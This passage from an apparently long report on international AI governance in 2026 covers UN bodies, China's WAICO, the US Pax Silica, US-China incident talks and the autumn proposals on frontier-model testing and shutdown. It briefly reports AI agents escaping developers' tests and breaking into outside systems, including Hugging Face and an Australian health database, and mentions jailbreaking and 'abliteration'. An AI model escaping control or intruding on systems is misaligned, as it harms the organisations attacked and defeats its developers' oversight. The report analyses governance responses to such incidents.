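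*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) soon raised those questions again. It alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A conflict of interest does not prove that a donor changed a finding, and the panel's brief on OpenAI four days earlier was unflattering to the company. Full declarations would have let readers judge for themselves whether donors had influenced the panel's findings.

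McNeil objects to the UN's aims. He argues that the UN warns about concentrated power over AI while promoting AI's rapid spread, which brings the companies that hold this power more users and investment. A country might build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's models. McNeil wants reforms that redistribute control over such resources. The panel's mandate does not let it prescribe these reforms, but it did suggest that the proposed global fund might help. McNeil doubts that a fund relying on technology companies' contributions would make countries less dependent on those companies.

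### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives a lower figure of 163 national delegations, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations. Even 163 is far more than the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

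The programme had four themes:

- the opportunities AI offers and its wider implications
- divides between countries in access and capacity
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

Six months of consultations produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

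Organisations chose whether to write, so the submissions were not a representative poll, but the split is plausible. A health ministry without computers or trained staff has more urgent problems than safety testing at a company in California, while many groups write to the UN about AI because they are worried about it. The two priorities also overlap, because a country without its own experts cannot check whether a foreign model is safe in local languages.

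The United States sent a working-level delegation. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty. For the EU, Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, said that governments need trustworthy scientific evidence from an independent source, and he warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the Dialogue may not cover.

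The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" identified by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. These are that AI holds promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks; that poorer countries need investment, skills and computing power; that human rights, and especially children's protection, matter throughout a system's life; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The four areas do not include safety, although it had its own theme in Geneva and was most groups' first priority. They also do not include testing models, reporting incidents or setting thresholds.

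Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion whose participants were divided on the outcome. Several were optimistic, and more than one thought that governments in the global South had their first real chance to shape how the world governs AI. Others found the discussion abstract. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) for financing and measurable progress to back up governments' existing promises.

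### The AI for Good Global Commission

On 2 July, just before the Dialogue, the International Telecommunication Union launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwandan President Paul Kagame and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and government, leaders of UN agencies, and company executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic. At its first meeting, on 8 July, the commission made the divide facing the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority.

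Meeting that goal requires companies' money and equipment, so it makes sense to include their leaders. Those leaders also serve alongside the presidents of countries that may buy their companies' products. The commission would be a poor place to decide what those companies must disclose, and its stated priority does not include that task.

### Universal membership and slow results

The UN's slowness is mostly political. Governments promised the scientific panel in September 2024, but it did not meet until March 2026. The panel then wrote a report in about three months and responded to the Hugging Face break-in before the end of September. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, according to CFR, though it uses that time for extensive review. The AI panel's speed leaves less time for such review, which is a greater concern while outsiders know little about how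 it settles disagreements.

Universal membership also makes it hard to agree on anything precise. The ten members of the testing network could compare scores on the same model and work out why they differed. A meeting of 163 delegations seems unlikely to manage that in two days. The United States and China seem unlikely to accept a common duty to disclose test results just because a majority wanted one, and General Assembly resolutions could not impose it. The Security Council, which has also held meetings on AI, can bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

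The wider membership has still changed what governments discuss. The G7 and the Bletchley summit paid little attention to who owns the computers, and a ministry in Dakar cannot learn from a company's safety framework whether a model gives sound medical advice in Wolof. The panel gives countries without a testing institute a free account of the evidence, written by people from 37 countries. One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, not to create new frameworks. That is a realistic aim if those institutions are willing to be coordinated.

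The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. There will be a new Secretary-General by then, since Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The General Assembly has not authorised a third session. If it does not extend the Dialogue, the forum will stop meeting after 2027, but the panel that reports to it will keep writing annual reports until 2029.

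## Groupings led by China and by the United States

China and the United States both take part in the UN's work on AI, but each has also built its own forums. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN's Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. The main American project, Pax Silica, deals with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The two governments also began direct talks on AI in 2026.

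### China's proposals from 2023 to 2025

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The text, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission, calls on countries to give equal weight to development and security. It says governments should test and manage AI systems according to their level of risk. It also says developers should make systems easier to explain and predict, avoid discrimination in data and algorithms, and keep AI under human control.

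Much of this is close to the OECD Principles, and the initiative differs mainly in its emphasis on sovereignty. It calls on suppliers to respect the laws of the countries where they sell AI, and it opposes anyone using AI to interfere in another country's affairs. China also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI, an evident reference to American export controls. A bank that used a biased loan-scoring system would be acting against the initiative, but the initiative gives loan applicants no way to complain.

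China released its *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan calls AI a potential "international public good". It is more practical than China's earlier initiative and mostly concerns development, including infrastructure, data, open-source software and training for poorer countries. On risk, it proposes tiered management, shared information about threats and a way of responding to emergencies. On transparency, it supports research into explaining AI systems and suggests making AI services traceable. It sets no pass marks for AI systems, unlike China's domestic rules, which set them for chatbots.

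China has also promoted its ideas in groups it does not control. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. They called for the UN to be at the centre of global governance and for fair access for developing countries, and raised concerns about algorithmic bias, privacy and transparency. Brazil hosted the meeting, and the statement reflects the views of the global South as much as China's.

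The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China, Russia, India and Kazakhstan, have also issued a declaration on AI. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, members agree to coordinate governance rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty". They also plan to encourage investment through the group's association of banks, and any funding for members' AI projects would be voluntary.

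### What the WAICO agreement contains

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference in July 2025. The founding agreement creates an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO is not a UN agency, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

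Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. It covers only civilian AI and has four purposes: making human-centred AI available to all, expanding cooperation in a fair environment, narrowing the gap in access, and addressing risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. To pursue them, WAICO is to:

- match members that need AI technology or services with members that can supply them
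- help countries build their own AI capacity
- coordinate members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- support joint research and open-source AI
- promote global governance that fits with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organisations

The third task could eventually matter most for risk and transparency, because common standards might specify how developers test models or what they disclose. For now, the agreement's purposes and tasks, as Magliveras describes them, do not include testing models, collecting incident reports or handling complaints. They mention ethics but not human rights, which appear in the title of the Council of Europe's convention.

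A council of member states, supported by a secretariat, will make decisions. At least two-thirds of members must be present, and they must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would carry a decision if all 20 voted. Magliveras puts the figure at 13, which is just under two-thirds. No member has a veto under this rule, so China could in principle be outvoted in an organisation it created.

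The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that with three members, two would be enough for a meeting, and a single vote in favour could carry a decision if the other member present abstained. The low requirement lets WAICO start quickly, but an organisation of three countries could hardly claim to represent the world. The Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, is still waiting for enough ratifications to take effect.

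Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the UN's Universal Postal Union, which has a separate class for the least developed countries. WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals if its council approves and the money does not distort its work. The second condition will need careful enforcement if AI companies donate, since one of WAICO's tasks is to match buyers with suppliers.

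Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce binding rules, which he does not expect from the UN's current initiatives. Little in the agreement points to such rules so far. It is a treaty, unlike the OECD's Recommendation, but the clearest duty he identifies in it is paying the annual contribution. Any rules would also apply to private developers only through national law.

### Who has joined, and what has happened since

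The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders. Most of the others are African or Asian, including Kenya, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Pakistan. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to 37 within about two weeks.

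The Shanghai conference also produced an action plan on AI cooperation and another on ethical governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that the cooperation plan has eight areas, including security governance. China also released a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries, much like the one India had launched in New Delhi five months earlier.

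Xi's most specific offer was 5,000 places over five years on AI training courses for people from developing countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Divided evenly among WAICO's first 37 signatories, that would be about 27 places per country per year. This could help a small ministry with no AI specialists more than another set of principles would.

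China also used its year as host of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, to promote its ideas. Xi had promoted WAICO at APEC's 2025 summit in South Korea, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. China scheduled a meeting of APEC's digital and AI ministers and a forum run by its internet regulator for July 2026, days after the WAICO signing. Officials expected the ministers to issue a joint statement and the forum to produce an "action initiative" on AI development. But APEC works by consensus and the United States is a member, so China had less freedom there than in WAICO.

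### Disagreement over WAICO's purpose

Experts interviewed for *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, disagree about what China wants from WAICO. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, sees it as a way to make state control of information more acceptable. He argues that it can do this without replacing existing forums, by training officials, helping to write standards and building networks. WAICO's members can then promote Chinese approaches elsewhere, he says.

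Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, considers WAICO, on present evidence, mostly a collection of projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it may be a mistake to see it mainly as a rule-making body. Chinese norms might spread through data centres and cheap open models rather than official documents.

The agreement's list of tasks fits Blablová's reading better, because most of the tasks concern access and cooperation. Caster's warning concerns the effects such activities may have over many years, so the first few months cannot show whether it is right. Blablová also sees a possible safety benefit. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, and WAICO could encourage better testing as those models spread. Its members would first have to agree to add testing to its work.

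### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing the technology supply chain. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and the others were Kazakhstan, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the EU. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than 12 other countries took part as affiliates.

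At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which supports a "pro-growth approach" to AI. The statement has a wider group of signatories than Pax Silica, and signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica.

In Pax Silica's first funding call, on 1 July, the State Department offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects. Congress had originally provided the money under a law to support the chip industry. The plan is to build a platform that verifies where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from, so that they can pass through ports faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities will test it first.

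This is a kind of transparency about shipped goods. It could let a customs officer check where a chip came from, but not whether a model trained on it is safe. Governments that want to discuss model testing with the United States have to do so elsewhere, such as in the network of testing institutes.

Supply chains still affect AI governance because a government that controls access to advanced chips can influence who is able to train a frontier model, which no voluntary code has done. The United States uses export controls for this purpose, and Pax Silica can make it easier for allies to manage without Chinese suppliers. Neither measure sets rules for how developers with enough chips behave.

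### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held no official dialogue on AI in 2025, Trump's first year back in office. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in the United States in September as part of regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

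Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September the two sides announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

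The channel could be useful in an emergency. If an AI agent developed in one country broke into computer systems in the other, much as OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's, officials might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A quick message explaining that a company had lost control of its agent could prevent retaliation if the other side believed it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each government to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own country's models. But in mid-November, the US and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was also unclear how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert. The OECD's incident definitions could be a starting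 point, but they cover everything from a biased loan-scoring system to a failed power grid, far more than two rival governments would want to share.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global regulation that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Their positions are partly compatible, because Trump can reject global rules and still accept a private arrangement with China.

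Bessent said afterwards that both Trump and Xi wanted a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). For civilian AI, the incident channel is still the two governments' most concrete agreement.

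Holding the talks alongside trade negotiations gets them the attention of senior officials but also exposes them to trade disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

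### Are there two blocs?

Commentators often describe AI governance as splitting into a Chinese bloc and an American one. Several countries do not fit that description:

| Country | Groups that include China | Groups that include the United States or its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | WAICO, Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | Pax Silica |
| India | BRICS, Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | Pax Silica, Global Partnership on AI |
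| Kenya | WAICO | The testing institutes' network |
| Brazil | WAICO, BRICS | Global Partnership on AI |
| Serbia | WAICO | Global Partnership on AI |
| Georgia | WAICO | Council of Europe convention (signed) |

Kazakhstan is the clearest case of overlap because it joined China's and the United States' own projects three weeks apart. Its president says in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future. Kazakhstan has minerals to sell and needs technology and investment, so it has good reason to work with both sides. The other overlaps are weaker evidence because the Global Partnership and the Council of Europe are not American projects.

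The American side is also divided over AI rules. Five weeks after the EU joined Pax Silica, its AI Office gained powers to fine developers of general-purpose models, while Trump opposes binding international rules. The EU and the United States can cooperate on chips without agreeing on what developers should disclose.

China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. That rules out a complete split but shows little else, because the declaration required almost nothing of either country. The September agreement on an incident channel is better evidence that they can cooperate, because the channel would work only if each told its rival about its own companies' failures.

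The division is real where access to hardware or models is at stake. Neither Pax Silica nor the institutes' testing network includes China. Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO. If WAICO begins to coordinate standards, Kenyan officials could bring the network's testing methods into its discussions, but Kenya has few specialists and could not do this alone for long.

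## Autumn 2026: calls for common rules on frontier AI

During 2026, AI agents escaped from their developers' tests, exploited security flaws and entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Between September and December, governments, companies and the UN Secretary-General responded by proposing common rules for frontier models. Most of the proposals called for independent testing, shared reports of serious incidents and human control over AI, but few specified who would make developers comply.

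### The Call for Control

The first statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), came out on 21 September. The leaders of Norway and Finland head its list of 22 signatures, which come from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya are among the signatories. The United States and China, which have the leading developers, had not signed by 22 September, and neither had Britain, France, Japan or India.

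The signatories called on three groups to act:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
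- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The request to UN members is the most ambitious. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds and decides how to respond when a model reaches one. The leaders' request would also involve governments when a model crosses a threshold. But they asked UN members only to "explore" the idea, and did not propose a threshold or say what states should do once they met.

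The call for "mandatory" testing is also weaker than it looks, because the leaders listed testing among the things companies should put in their own protocols and did not ask governments to require it by law. Companies can change their own protocols, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. EU law already requires testing of models with systemic risk, so European signatories were mostly asking others to catch up.

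Testing before deployment would not have prevented the summer's best-known incident either, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped while OpenAI was testing them. Rules that apply only from deployment take effect too late to prevent that kind of accident.

### The Security Council in September

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's main debate that month, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. In his speech, Donald Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General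 Assembly* (2026).

France held the presidency of the Security Council and called a meeting of ministers for the following day. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

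Four guests addressed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals. All four wanted better incident reporting. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted incidents classified quickly and accurately, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other about vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

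Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that had been the victim in July, went furthest by suggesting that companies be made to share full agent traces, which record what an agent did step by step. Outsiders would learn much more from a complete trace than from a company's summary of what went wrong. But a trace could also contain personal data or show attackers an unfixed flaw, so somebody would have to decide what to withhold and for how long. Delangue also called for wider use of open-source AI, which fits his company's business, and warned against basing decisions about AI on frightening stories.

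Altman called for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This condition is stricter than OpenAI's own framework, as revised in 2025, which makes some allowance for what rivals have already released.

Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify that others were keeping their promises. In June he had asked the G7 for a US-led coalition that would isolate China. The two plans could coexist, but the bioweapons ban would have a large gap if China did not join.

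The governments in the room disagreed about what should follow:

- **United States:** Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that concern about control was no reason to pause development or to constrain AI with a new global governance structure.
- **China:** Ambassador Fu Cong wanted countries to be free to choose their AI technology and to promote open-source models. He warned against a technology "clique" that forced others to take sides, according to ABC News' *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026).
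- **Russia:** Its deputy ambassador said each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus, as 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report.
- **Britain:** Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the companies were right that nobody could leave it to them to prevent a disaster. He wanted a single set of global standards.
- **France:** Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged countries to write common rules within the UN and strengthen oversight.

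The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China as calling for shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says it does not oppose international oversight within the UN. China's position is therefore closer to France's than the US position is. But China gives up little by supporting UN oversight as long as the United States opposes it, and China had not signed the Call for Control, which also asked UN members to consider a new institution.

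A binding decision was unlikely because the United States and Russia, which both hold a veto, had spoken against common controls. The United States did accept some other commitments. Within a week, Trump had agreed to an incident channel with China and signed the voluntary White House accord with six company leaders. His administration mainly objects to international institutions that might constrain American companies.

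### What governments and companies promised in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed. The signatories made promises of their own, whereas the Call for Control had mostly told others what to do.

Published lists of the signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), dated 10 November, lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), published the same day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits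 Sakana AI, for a total of nine countries and nine companies. Late signatures do not explain the difference, because the Dutch page went online several hours before the article and dates all the signatures to 9 November. The Dutch list is probably more reliable on which governments signed, since one of them published it.

The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025, complaining that it did too little on national security. Its signature on the new text is consistent with that complaint.

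The Paris Call has three main commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. Signatories "commit" or "agree" to some measures, but they only recognise that others would be useful, and they can decide for themselves when still others apply.

| Subject | Firm promise | Weaker wording |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Everyone will work on a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". |
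| Publication | Everyone will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. | A public repository "could" include test methods, benchmarks and results. |
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. | None |
| Shutdown | Developers will have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. | None |
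| Incidents | Everyone is committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning. | Signatories "recognize the value" of common incident categories and of exploring a cooperation mechanism. |
| Company governance | Developers will work on clear responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight. | Developers "recognize the importance" of constant monitoring and of protecting internal researchers. |
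| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels. | None |
| Liability | None | Governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. |

The promise on publication could make a difference because companies' reports to the OECD rarely gave test results, and the American testing centre announced how many models it had evaluated but not what it found. Results in a standard format would let outsiders compare models from different developers. But the signatories still decide which findings are sensitive, and they set no deadline for publishing the rest.

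The shutdown promise best fits that summer's accidents because it covers training and internal use, before a model reaches the public. But it requires only that developers have a way to stop a model, and does not specify when they must use it. Developers also cannot shut down copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledged the related problem of "abliteration", altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but adopted no measure against it.

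The text is inconsistent on independent testing. In one passage, the signatories commit themselves without exception to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with credible third-party evaluation. The paragraph on developers limits independent evaluation to cases where it is appropriate and consistent with existing practice. A company can cite this second passage to avoid an outside test.

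The effect of the commitment to comply with national standards also depends on the country. It adds little in the EU, which already has rules and a regulator, and requires nothing of companies in countries without standards for frontier models.

The Paris Call's whistleblower promise is broader than California's law, which gives special protections mainly to employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Under the Call, governments should also give other people with relevant information a safe way to raise reasonable concerns about systemic risks. Each government still has to set up this channel and protect the people who use it from retaliation.

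CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call "lacks teeth". The criticism is fair to its international arrangements, since the signatories created no inspector, penalty or shared limit on risk. It is less fair to the promises on disclosure, shutdown and publication, which are specific enough for journalists and researchers to check. For instance, they could ask OpenAI or Mistral for its standardised findings and report any failure to produce them.

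People harmed by everyday uses of AI get very little from either text. The governments in Paris discussed liability only for large-scale damage, so a loan applicant rejected by a biased system would have to rely on other laws. Both groups of signatories focused on frontier models, much as the organisers of the Bletchley summit had.

### Guterres's deadline at Bridgetown

Two weeks later, Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. At its close on 23 November, Guterres urged UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses so that others did not have to discover the same dangers alone.

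The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports three possible starting points: safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Guterres said protection against AI risks was still fragmented and that governments were too often "playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind".

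The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, gave the meeting a second theme. She wanted all countries to be able to develop and test AI themselves and to choose how they use it. Participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips most AI systems run on, to give each country a basic level of computing power. They also wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks, especially in the Global South. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity.

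These proposals bear directly on safety, because a small country cannot check a developer's claims without hardware to run tests or people who can interpret them. The Call for Control had made a similar point about access to evaluation. The participants in Bridgetown also suggested a practical way to provide the computing power, though they still needed someone to pay for it.

Guterres explained his idea further on 24 November, in a Security Council debate about resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also said that AI companies must be accountable. He compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said earned public trust because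 governments held their makers to account.

That comparison is a better argument for binding rules than for another voluntary code. Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before airlines can fly passengers in a new model, whereas the Paris signatories can decide for themselves when an outside test is appropriate. But national authorities do most of that regulating, so Guterres's examples do not by themselves show that AI needs a global regulator.

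A year is very little time by UN standards, since the scientific panel alone took 18 months to go from promise to first meeting. Guterres is about to leave office, so his successor will have to decide whether to press for the deadline. The Global Dialogue's session in May 2027 is an obvious place for governments to start, but its mandate covers discussion, not negotiating rules.

### The Dumfries House Principles

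King Charles III met AI executives, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions of international affairs, then developed ten principles with the participants in confidential talks and published them on 4 December.

*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress but treat caution at the frontier as common sense. Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, be safe, honest and transparent by design, and share its benefits and burdens fairly. People should stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and nobody should have unaccountable power over the technology. Other principles concern fulfilling work and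 wider access to education. These social aims set the text apart from the Paris Call, but Ditchley gave no one a specific duty to achieve them.

The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose staff helped develop the principles, but it lists no signatories. Ditchley states that the principles are meant to help companies and governments judge their own choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

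The King's invitation attracted companies that had stayed away from Paris, notably Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Hassabis called for at least ten times more resources and talent in safety and security research, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). That was his personal view, and the published principles do not commit Google to any spending.

### Who would test, see the results and enforce the rules

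The principles are too general for a close comparison with the other proposals. The Call for Control, the Paris Call and Guterres's framework differ on practical points that matter to a developer:

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Guterres's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Companies, before deployment, with independent evaluators | Developers, with independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Not settled, though countries would agree on common methods |
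| Who sees the results | Evaluators get access to models; governments share reports of serious incidents | The public sees non-sensitive findings | Countries share information on incidents and near misses |
| What triggers action | A model crosses a capability threshold, which nobody has defined | A serious incident should lead to an alert; there is no common risk limit | Not settled |
| Who enforces the rules | Nobody yet; a future institution might verify compliance | National authorities, where they have standards | Independent oversight, which nobody has designed |

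Suppose an agent escapes during an internal test next year and breaks into a hospital's computers in another country. Under the Paris Call, its developer should have a way to shut it down, and everyone involved should share information quickly. The signatories have not agreed on which incidents count as serious, who must send the first warning or how soon. Under the Call for Control, governments would share a report afterwards and might also meet if the agent had crossed an agreed threshold. Guterres's framework would presumably settle some of these details, but governments have not started writing it.

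The hospital would be worse off if the developer had signed nothing. None of the autumn texts applies to such a company unless its own government, or a country where it does business, has a suitable law. EU regulators could demand information if the company sells its model in the EU, though lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers accidents during testing. This is the main reason to want an agreement that includes the United States and China, even if it is less strict than the one European governments would write.

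### Britain's plan for the G20

The G20 includes both countries, as well as India, Russia and the EU. Its leaders had reached no agreement on the autumn's proposals by early December, because their 2026 summit in Miami was still to come. Britain takes over the presidency in January 2027 and plans to make AI one of its main subjects.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted leaders to approve a global agreement at their summit in Manchester. Its core principle would be that people always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and lists three elements: people's ability to intervene, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Britain also plans its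 own legislation.

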